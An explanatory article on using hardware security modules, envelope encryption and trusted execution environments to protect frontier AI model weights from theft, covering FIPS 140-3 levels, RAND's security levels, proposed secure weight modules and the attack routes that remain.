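# Hardware Security Modules for Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights

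## What is a hardware security module, and how does it guard a model's weights?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them in readable form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry lists payment systems, digital identity and public key infrastructure (the system of certificates behind secure websites) as common uses. A newer use is protecting an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key under the HSM's control, so only people and machines with permission to use that key can turn the encrypted file back into a working model.

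Weights warrant this protection because producing them accounts for most of the expense of building a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. The copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024.

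A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, has 2 TB of weights. This size is realistic, since *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A modern encryption key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Once the developer has encrypted the weights, a thief who copies all of them cannot use them without the key. As long as the weights stay encrypted, the developer therefore only has to keep 32 bytes secret instead of 2 TB.

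### Inside the device

*Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies that an HSM "is or contains a cryptographic module". The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), starts from a cryptographic boundary, an explicitly defined perimeter around all of the module's components. An HSM's boundary encloses a processor, memory, a source of random numbers and the keys. The server that sends requests to the HSM and the people who administer that server are outside the boundary.

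When sensors monitoring the boundary detect an intrusion, the module zeroizes its keys, meaning it erases them beyond recovery. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a chipmaker's guide to the US standard, describes this erasure as immediate, which is feasible because keys are so small. A device can wipe 32 bytes before a drill gets far, but it could not overwrite 2 TB in that time.

An attacker may also leave the case intact and try to make the electronics malfunction with voltage spikes, radiation, lasers or a distorted clock signal. ISO/IEC calls this fault induction. Better modules detect abnormal voltages and temperatures and shut down or erase their keys.

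An HSM also protects keys by accepting only a narrow set of commands. It can generate a key, encrypt or decrypt with it, sign with it and destroy it. If the operator has marked a key as non-exportable, no command outputs it in readable form. An attacker who takes over the server can therefore send the HSM requests for as long as the access lasts, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as a shift from needing to know the key to needing authorisation to use it in order to decrypt the model.

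### The FIPS 140-3 levels

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, is the US standard for these devices. It defines four levels and takes its detailed requirements from the ISO/IEC standard. Independent accredited laboratories test vendors' modules, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates those that conform. The table lists the requirements most relevant to an HSM, condensed from a summary by the testing firm atsec (2019).

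| FIPS level | Physical protection | Access by operators | Secret keys that people carry in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Logically separate roles | Readable form allowed |
| 2 | Adds tamper evidence and an opaque cover | Authentication by role or by identity | Readable form allowed |
| 3 | Adds a strong enclosure or coating, tamper response on covers and doors, and protection from probing | Authentication by identity | Encrypted, through a trusted channel, or split among people |
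| 4 | Adds a tamper-responding envelope, protection against abnormal conditions, and fault-injection defences | Multi-factor authentication | As at FIPS level 3 |

The biggest increase in physical protection is from FIPS level 2 to level 3. With a level 2 module, the owner can see from a broken seal that somebody got in. A level 3 module should have erased its unprotected keys by the time the cover is off. At level 4, detection covers the entire enclosure, so drilling through a side wall should also trigger erasure. NIST's *Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) recommends level 4 for physically unprotected places. This draft has been retired, but it explains the levels more plainly than the final text does.

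A certificate doesn't guarantee that a particular module is secure, as NIST itself warns in FIPS 140-3. The standard's examples of adversaries include hackers, political activists and economic competitors, but not foreign intelligence services. It also says a good security system should aim to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, which is difficult when the weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Buyers should also check which version of the standard a certificate covers. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page set September 21, 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list, and NIST tells agencies not to base purchases on that list.

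### Encrypting 2 TB with a key that the HSM wraps

The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. The data key encrypts the weights. The wrapping key encrypts the data key and stays in the HSM. For the example model it goes like this:

1. A random number generator produces a 32-byte data key.
2. An ordinary server encrypts the 2 TB of weights with the data key.
3. The server sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts ("wraps") it under the wrapping key and returns the result.
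4. The server stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights, then erases its readable copies of both the data key and the weights.

Storage now holds 2 TB of encrypted weights and a wrapped data key of a few dozen bytes. Neither is useful without the wrapping key. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the HSM, gets the data key back and decrypts the weights itself.

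If step 2 uses counter mode, a common way to encrypt large files, the counter must never repeat under one key. Counter mode generates a stream of pseudorandom bits from the key and the counter, then combines that stream with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that undoes itself when repeated. If the same stretch of stream covers two pieces of data, an attacker can cancel the stream by XORing the two encrypted pieces together. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026), which proposes a design for protecting models on small devices, shows that this leaks information about models with many zero weights.

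The server, rather than the HSM, decrypts the weights, partly for speed. Naskar measured 4.2 nanoseconds for a laptop-class Intel processor to generate the stream for 64 bytes. At that rate, about 15 GB per second, a single machine could process the 2 TB in a little over two minutes if storage and memory kept up. A hypothetical HSM running at 1 GB per second would need 33 minutes, and every group of servers loading the model would have to queue for it. Sending the weights through the HSM would also gain nothing, because it would return the same readable weights that the server could have produced itself.

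### Who can use the key

The HSM authenticates whoever asks it to unwrap the data key. FIPS level 3 requires identity-based authentication, and level 4 requires at least two factors, such as a password and a physical token. For the most dangerous operations, an organisation can also require quorum approval, which means that a set number of authorised people must consent, such as three out of five. With that quorum, a corrupt administrator cannot export or destroy a key alone, and work can continue when two of the five are absent.

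A quorum can work in two ways: the HSM can hold the whole key and act only after three people have authenticated and approved, or the key can be split into pieces. The closest thing to a split key in atsec's summary of FIPS 140-3 is split knowledge, one of the permitted ways for people to carry a key into or out of a module at the upper two levels. NIST's 2009 draft defines split knowledge as dividing a key into components that individually give no knowledge of the original. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's scheme does this for three out of five people. It places the key at the point where a random parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each person a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, while two points leave every possible key equally likely. (The real scheme uses modular arithmetic, but the idea is the same.)

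Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each time the key management system is used to decrypt weights, which makes misuse visible. This system creates, stores, rotates and grants use of keys. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping it offline except when a server needs to load the weights, so that unexpected requests can't reach it.

Rotation, the periodic replacement of keys, takes little computation for the wrapping key because the HSM only unwraps the data key and wraps it again under a new key, leaving the 2 TB of encrypted weights unchanged. If the data key has leaked, someone must re-encrypt all 2 TB with a new one, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy can still read it with the old key. Destroying the wrapping key and its backups immediately and permanently makes every stored copy of the encrypted weights useless, but it doesn't affect a readable copy left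 on a training server.

### Releasing the key to a server that can prove what it is running

Human approval suits rare events, but servers running a model routinely restart and need the data key again, so developers can instead make the key's release depend on the state of the machine. This relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read. Running work inside TEEs to protect data while it is in use is called confidential computing. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the code it is running. ISO/IEC (2025), the latest edition of the module standard, now defines attestation for cryptographic modules too.

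Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design. Applied to the example, with an HSM holding the wrapping key behind the key management system, a release runs as follows:

1. The server copies the 2 TB of encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage.
2. Its hardware computes hashes, short digital fingerprints, of the boot software, the operating system and the program in the TEE.
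3. The program creates a fresh key pair. The hardware signs a document containing the hashes and the public half of the pair.
4. The program opens an encrypted connection to the key management system and sends the signed document with the wrapped data key.
5. The key management system verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved code. If they match, the HSM unwraps the data key, and the system returns it encrypted under the fresh public key.
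6. Only the program in the TEE has the private half, so only that program can recover the 32 bytes. It decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of the accelerators, the chips that run the model.

The program contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them by taking it apart. It must do nothing with the weights except run the model. Attestation shows that a server is running a particular program, but not whether that program is safe, so people have to audit the source code. They also have to confirm that the audited source produced the program in use, for instance by building it independently and comparing the results.

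Step 6 is difficult in practice. Nvidia's H100 accelerator supports confidential computing natively and can receive encrypted weights. Accelerators without this support receive the weights unencrypted from the main processor, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". The standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 2 TB of weights would need at least 25 of them, and the paper excludes the security of the links between accelerators from its scope.

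### How an HSM compares with its neighbours

A software key store does the same key management without the protective hardware. Its keys pass through ordinary memory, and NIST warns in a draft report on machine identities that secrets in memory are at risk because they lack protection while in use. NIST's 2009 draft capped purely software modules at FIPS level 2. Some software services are called "soft HSMs", a term that BSI's *Financial services secure cryptographic devices retail concepts and requirements*, a payments standard, describes as misleading.

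A cloud key management system may or may not keep its keys in HSMs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a cloud system the most convenient choice, partly because some cloud providers already support attestation-based release. But an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit the access policy to give themselves decryption rights, then unlock the weights without touching the hardware. Running a separate key management system prevents this, but the developer must then secure the keys, the network connection and the checking of attestations. A third option is to put the key management system inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two strictest security levels as effectively requiring this.

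The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in most enterprise computers, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases TPM guidance*. Like an HSM, it protects keys, but wolfSSL's *What Is the Difference Between HSM, TPM, Secure Enclave, and Secure Element* notes that a TPM is part of one host machine, while an HSM can be a standalone device. Here, the TPM's main use is to help verify its host. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, TPM hardware supplies the hashes in step 2.

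An HSM performs a few fixed operations on small secrets, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) can run a whole program on a fast general-purpose processor, which is why the weights end up in the TEE. However, a TEE usually lacks an enclosure that erases its contents when opened.

### Where the protection stops

The chip that runs a model does arithmetic on the weights, so it needs them unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The data key therefore has to leave the HSM, and the decrypted weights have to exist outside it.

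Naskar read the weights of three small models from the memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer whose main processor and accelerator share memory. He had administrator access, used no software exploit, and recovered every byte. Data-centre accelerators have their own memory, so the same method would not carry over directly. No HSM, at any FIPS level, would have stopped him, because an ordinary HSM guards the weights only until a server decrypts them for use.

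## What do RAND and later guidance recommend?

RAND recommends that developers protect their keys more carefully at its lower security levels. It proposes a new kind of HSM for the highest level, which would never release readable weights, even to run the model.

Each of the five levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the level below it. To assign defences to levels, RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of about 38 kinds of attack. A defence generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. The table gives the rules for encryption and keys. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

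| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules for encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | At least 256-bit encryption in storage, with every key in a key management system and authentication before use |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Weights and keys on machines that run nothing less secure and serve no other organisation |
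| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A key that a TEE generates and that exists only inside it |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key, and weights only on an isolated network or inside a new device |

### From a key store to a key nobody can recover

The SL2 rule is meant to prevent keys from being left in readable form, and a software key store satisfies it. SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 does, so it bars machines that hold keys from also doing less sensitive work. This excludes the shared machines common in cloud computing. A dedicated HSM would comply, but so would an ordinary server used only to hold keys.

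At SL4, RAND recommends that the TEE generate the key and be the only place that stores it. This is stricter than having an HSM release a data key to an attested server, which puts the key in at least two places. Read literally, RAND's wording leaves no role for an HSM outside the TEE, and every TEE would need a copy of the weights encrypted with its own key. RAND doesn't explain how the weights would get into the TEE. RAND also recommends that the TEE withstand physical attack, and noted that accelerators' TEEs did not do so in 2024.

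The SL5 rule allows no way to recover a key, because a recovery system would give attackers a second way in. RAND lists weaker alternative access schemes among its types of attack. If staff lose the password or security key, nobody can recover the data, so a mistake could destroy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND accepts this risk because it ranks security well above availability at SL5.

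RAND describes its benchmarks as a starting point, not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. RAND doesn't rely on encryption alone, though. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

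The first four levels do not include HSMs, so a developer could follow the key rules up to SL4 without buying one. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, is more specific. It recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the encryption keys in an HSM. This is envelope encryption, which organisations can do with ordinary HSMs already on sale.

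### A device that holds the weights themselves

RAND mentions HSMs only at SL5, where it means a new kind of HSM for machine learning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that shares two authors with the 2024 report, calls it a secure weight module. The module would hold all 2 TB of weights, not just a wrapping key, and do all the arithmetic on them. A user would send in a prompt and get back a response, but no command would output the weights.

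The module would only run the model (inference) and train it further (fine-tuning). RAND wants the hardware to enforce these limits, so that security doesn't depend only on checking the signature on the code inside. A tamperproof enclosure would protect the whole device against advanced physical attacks.

Fine-tuning is dangerous because it can let a user read the weights. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. A user who could supply any formula for the loss could choose one that equals the first weight, read the result, and repeat this for every other weight. The module would therefore have to restrict the loss formula and other settings. RAND's test is whether extracting the weights would take more requests than the device is likely to receive in its lifetime.

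RAND bases this on the root certificate authority, an organisation whose private key underpins the certificates of secure websites. Huge numbers of people depend on that key, but nobody needs to see it, so it can stay inside a device that only signs data. RAND judges the same approach for weights "far more robust" than anything else in its report. It exposes much less to attack, limits everyone to a few predetermined operations, resists physical attack better, and leaves less room for staff to misconfigure something or ignore a policy.

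The analogy is imperfect because cryptographers designed signatures so that seeing many of them does not reveal the key. Language models weren't designed this way, and every response carries some information about the weights. Gekker and colleagues say decades of research made HSM operations provably safe and that no equivalent work exists for AI inference. RAND also acknowledges that the module wouldn't stop abuse of the requests it is supposed to accept.

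The alternative at SL5 is a completely isolated network. Researchers can work with the weights more freely there, but data can leave only rarely, in small amounts, on media that are easy to destroy, and several people must review and approve it first. This suits training and research but not a product with millions of online users, so RAND expected developers to need both the network and the modules. They would train the model on the isolated network and load the finished weights into modules there. Only the modules could carry the weights out, and they would then run the model for customers and staff.

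RAND left several design questions open:

- Can one module copy its weights to another? A company facing a surge in demand would want this, but it means building a command that sends the weights out, even if only in encrypted form. An attacker who could impersonate a module might receive them.
- How would accelerators keep their weights in step during training? A 2 TB model doesn't fit on one chip, so either the enclosure must surround a whole group of chips or the links between them need protection as well.
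- How can the device return gradients, the numbers that guide training, without leaking weights?

The last problem is easy to see in a model with one layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*. If a user submits a gradient *g* for the output, the matching gradient for the input is *W*ᵀ*g*. Setting *g* to 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else returns a row of *W*, so a user could copy a table with 1,000 rows in 1,000 requests. The method doesn't work this simply on real models, which have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, but it shows how an interface can leak weights without ever outputting them directly.

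### The missing "Security Level 6"

RAND says the module's enclosure should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3 defines only four levels. RAND may have meant Level 4 or wanted something stricter than the standard offers, but the text doesn't make clear which.

Nobody can yet meet the module's most important physical requirement as written, because the criteria for testing a device against it don't exist. FIPS level 4, the strictest certificate a module could earn, is probably not enough for SL5. RAND warns that conforming to the standard may not suffice and recommends getting specialised guidance from national security agencies. Because FIPS 140-3 doesn't explicitly address state attackers, Gekker and colleagues call for a new specification covering intrusion detection, erasure, hardened enclosures, and attacks that exploit a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

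### Plans for reaching SL5

Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, has since addressed who should pay for such hardware in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The paper argues that companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors who spend less. It proposes that the US government fund the missing technology so that companies could adopt SL5 quickly if it became necessary.

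For hardware, Nevo wants agencies to license or release anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has kept to itself, and to set up sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware. Research funders would pay for components that resist physical attack and for better confidential computing, at least until engineers have tested them in realistic conditions. The government would also build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. These could house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The proposal doesn't mention HSMs or the weight module by name, but its hardware research would supply much of what the module needs.

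The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, published a more detailed plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The document is a draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and released publicly in May. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

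The draft builds on RAND's isolated network rather than its module. Its main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research, where the model earns more by working internally than by serving customers. Such a company can afford to cut the model off from the internet. Inside the isolated network, the weights stay in still more restricted areas called weight enclaves. The main requirements for keys and cryptographic hardware are these:

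- Every accelerator in a weight enclave has its own secure element, a protected store for keys that the host server cannot read. The manufacturer builds in an identity key, which the accelerator uses for attestation.
- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host can reach. It must shut the host out before decrypting data, and encrypt the data again before letting the host back in.
- Accelerators encrypt everything they send to each other.
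- Tamper protection covers every place where confidential data are readable, including the computing cores and memory, and may erase the data when it detects an intrusion.
- Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them, through either split knowledge or an approval system.
- Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, each certified to at least FIPS level 3.

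These rules would give an accelerator several of the module's properties, and encrypted links address part of RAND's question about keeping chips synchronized. But the accelerator would still run a wider range of programs than the module, including training and research code. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker might combine individually approved operations to smuggle data out. They suggest having the chip accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. They leave open whether either method would work for the expected workloads.

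Current hardware also falls short of the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the main processor, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Companies would have to negotiate with chipmakers for the missing features before the chip designs are final, since nobody can add them afterwards.

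FIPS level 3 looks modest for a standard meant to defend against the most capable states. The draft requires it only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and the task force is unsure whether it is enough. According to the draft, NSA-certified "Type 1" encryptors meet a higher standard, but only governments and their contractors can get them. The draft doesn't mention HSMs or the weight module. This isn't evidence that the task force rejected them, because version 0.1 covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, and later versions will add most of the controls from existing high-security standards.

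### How experts ranked the module in 2026

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues brought the module back as a research priority. They first sent 30 interview invitations, held five interviews, and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society expanded the list to 68 projects and scored the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing efforts in each area. Cost-effectiveness was importance divided by effort, then divided by one more than the number of existing efforts.

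Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and the weight module eighth, up from ninth after two projects on information sharing were merged. On cost-effectiveness, the module scored only 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a public collection of security resources.

The exact ranks don't mean much. In the averages, a 5 counted for 100 points and a 4 for only 10, so with 14 people voting, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by 6.4 points. The module averaged 35.5. One such change would have lifted it from ninth to fifth on the original list, and a change from a 5 to a 4 would have pushed it out of the top ten. Support for confidential computing is firmer. It averaged 42.7, and the experts disagreed about it less than about almost any other project, while disagreement about the module was slightly above average.

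The paper also discloses conflicts of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and assessments to AI companies, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper says its recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships could bring Irregular business, and its recommendations on AI agents could benefit Watertight AI. It doesn't list the weight module or confidential computing among the conflicted recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Still, the ranking is not a fully independent endorsement of the module, because two of the people who proposed it in 2024 co-wrote the new paper, and researchers from RAND and Irregular drew up the initial list of projects.

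Gekker and colleagues' main argument for the module is its simplicity. Even the best TEE depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Engineers might then be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure, which is impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues divide the work into five projects.

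One is an interface that limits how much each response reveals, for example by returning only the most likely tokens instead of the full list of probabilities, or by adding a little noise. The interface could also watch for suspicious patterns of requests. Another is an accelerator that can run models but not train them. It would keep the weights in write-once memory, separate from the memory for inputs and outputs, with fixed pathways between the two. RAND's device was also supposed to fine-tune models. Dropping fine-tuning removes the problem of leaking gradients, but developers would have to do all their training elsewhere and load each new version into fresh memory.

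A third project is the tamper-resistance specification. The paper cites industry estimates that developing protection against states takes 18 months to four years. A fourth project covers attestation, updates and keys. A module needs keys to prove that it is genuine and to receive encrypted weights. With today's TEEs, the chipmaker usually creates and controls the keys, but the paper suggests this may have to change for a module.

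The final project combines the others into a working module, ideally one that runs less than 10% slower than unprotected hardware. Gekker and colleagues expect this to be much harder than building an existing HSM, because it means putting what is effectively a whole AI accelerator inside a tamper-resistant case. They think the module is probably several years from being ready for use.

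## What can insiders and state attackers still do?

An attacker can steal the weights without breaking open an HSM by using its keys without removing them, waiting for a server to decrypt the weights, or recruiting the people who approve requests. The table lists the main routes and how far each kind of hardware would block them. The last column is a forecast, because nobody has built a secure weight module.

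| Route | Ordinary HSM | TEE | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing a key without stealing it | Open | Mostly closed: only approved code gets the key | Closed for copying, open for running the model |
| Reading weights after decryption | Open | Closed if the TEE has no flaws and covers the accelerators | Closed |
| Colluding approvers | Harder with a quorum | Open: they can approve code that leaks | Closed once the weights are inside |
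| Altered code or firmware | Open on the server | Mostly closed, unless the attacker can forge attestations | Mostly closed by limits in hardware |
| Compromised supplier | Open | Open | Open |
| Physical attack on the device | Closed to all but skilled states | Open | Meant to be closed, but untested |
| Copying through the legitimate interface | Open | Open | Narrowed |

### Misusing a key, and stealing one

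DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, kept its signing keys in an HSM in a heavily secured room, but in 2011 an intruder used them to forge certificates. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), a report on the breach by the security firm Fox-IT, the intruder entered through public web servers on June 17, reached the certificate servers on July 1, and created the first forged certificate on July 10. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates. An attacker used one, for google.com, to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the breach on July 19 and thought it had contained it by the end of the month, but the google.com certificate surfaced on August 28.

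The HSM signed only with keys that staff had activated using a smartcard. But some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which requires an active key, so staff had evidently left some keys active. DigiNotar had almost no records of when anyone used the smartcards. It also kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and somebody had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT therefore couldn't rule out further forgeries.

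The same intrusion against model weights would do more lasting damage. A forger needs the HSM for every signature, so cutting off their access stops further forgeries. But an intruder who gets the HSM to unwrap a data key once can keep the 32-byte key permanently and decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with it. Releasing the key only to attested code makes this much harder. A weight module would give more protection, because it has no command that releases a usable key or the weights, though an intruder could still run the model while they had access.

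In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to China, used a copy of a 2016 Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including about 60,000 messages from the US State Department. Having the key let the group forge tokens on its own machines, which is the threat that non-exportable keys are meant to remove. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the group got the key. The case therefore isn't evidence that anyone defeated an HSM.

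The State Department caught the intrusion because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert. Microsoft could then invalidate the key, but there is no way to do the same to a decrypted copy of a model.

### Reading the weights after decryption

Once a server has decrypted the weights, the attacker can ignore the HSM. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program extract another's private data, possibly including weights, from an accelerator's memory. A TEE should prevent this, but it doesn't always. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

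Forgotten copies are a more ordinary problem, because a hardware security module can't protect a copy stored outside it. Training leaves intermediate versions behind, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and never delete it. Uber lost user data in a similar way, when attackers found database backups in a less secure environment.

### Colluding insiders

A three-out-of-five quorum requires an attacker to recruit three people instead of one. RAND's experts thought a serious attacker could easily recruit one. They estimated that bribery or persuasion would have a 60–80% chance of success against a technology company with only basic security for the most capable attackers at the level of a crime syndicate, and a chance above 80% for a top-priority state operation. They gave extortion the same scores.

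RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are. They might tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that the goal is transparency, and tell a colleague who fears AI that the goal is to slow it down. The approvers they recruit needn't share a motive or know about each other.

An attacker who controls two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change to the code that handles the weights and approve it overnight, without recruiting anyone. At SL4, RAND therefore wants such changes to wait at least 24 hours so that other people can notice them. Quorums also have exceptions. Experts told RAND that some people, for instance in operations or legal departments, may have emergency "break glass" access to every relevant encryption key.

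A TEE doesn't protect against collusion, because people decide which code it will accept. A weight module would protect the weights already inside it from collusion, since no number of approvals would release them. Colluders would have to act earlier, on the network where the developer trains the model.

RAND also limits how many people can access the weights. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

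### What an output limit buys

Whether 100 people is too many depends on how much data each can extract. RAND suggests letting approved researchers extract 1 GB a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts.

RAND warns that a thief could keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a decent model. The 2 TB example model uses 16 bits per weight, so the thief needs 500 GB. At 1 GB a month, one researcher would need 500 months, or about 42 years. Fifty colluding researchers, or one attacker controlling fifty accounts, would need ten months.

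RAND advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because thieves may find better ways to compress them or may need only part of the model. For the example model, that means assuming a thief needs to take only 200 GB.

| Limit | Output per year | Time to take 500 GB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 143 years | 57 years |
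| SL3: 1 GB a month, one researcher | 12 GB | 42 years | 17 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month, fifty accounts | 600 GB | 10 months | 4 months |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year, everyone combined | 20 GB | 25 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year, enforced in hardware | 100 GB | 5 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 600 GB | 10 months | 4 months |

These examples are inconsistent for a model of this size. Fifty accounts using their full quotas could take out 30% of the weights a year, far above the 1% that RAND suggests for everyone combined. Staying within 1% would limit each account to about 33 MB a month. At SL5, several people have to approve everything that leaves, although the limit itself looks just as loose.

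The limit of 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits per second (400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds). RAND thinks researchers could work within such a limit because a person can read at most about 100 bits per second.

Output limits protect weights because weights are large, so they don't protect small secrets such as keys. At 890 bits per second, an attacker could extract a 256-bit key in under a third of a second. A developer who relies on a rate limit still has to make sure that the rate-limited system holds no key worth stealing.

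In a heated debate, some of RAND's experts considered output limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. For example, the SL4 limit of 100 GB a year allows each copy of the model roughly 800 tokens per second across all its users, assuming about four bytes per token. A popular product would need many copies, each with its own limit, and an attacker with access to several could collect output from them all at once.

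### Altered firmware and compromised suppliers

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the firmware and secrets it relies on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware lets the attacker run code on the chip's built-in security processor. Weak access controls then let that code read the secret seed from which the chip's attestation key is derived. An attacker with the seed can sign false attestations, including ones that make a machine appear fully updated. A key management system that accepted them would send the data key to the attacker.

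An ordinary HSM wouldn't help, because it would answer a request that looked valid. A weight module should resist better because of its hardware limits.

All three kinds of hardware depend on an honest supplier. The closest precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. They weakened its products and read classified messages from dozens of countries over several decades. A dishonest HSM maker could similarly weaken the random number generator so that its output is predictable, then work out the keys without touching the device. At SL5, RAND wants developers to build hardware themselves or buy it from suppliers vetted by highly reliable sources, such as the national security community. This makes sense for defending against foreign states, but it was intelligence agencies that spied on Crypto AG's customers, and RAND acknowledges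 that companies have a much harder task where their own government's agencies might target them.

### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers defeated the main commercial TEEs with cheap equipment. The attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a computer's memory modules and their slots. TEEs encrypt what they store in memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server designs do so deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the traffic can notice when values repeat and gradually work out what they are.

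Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, SecurityWeek reported. The third, TEE.fail, works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that passed as fully trusted and up to date. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on TEEs in the main processor, so the team could also run accelerator workloads outside any TEE and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

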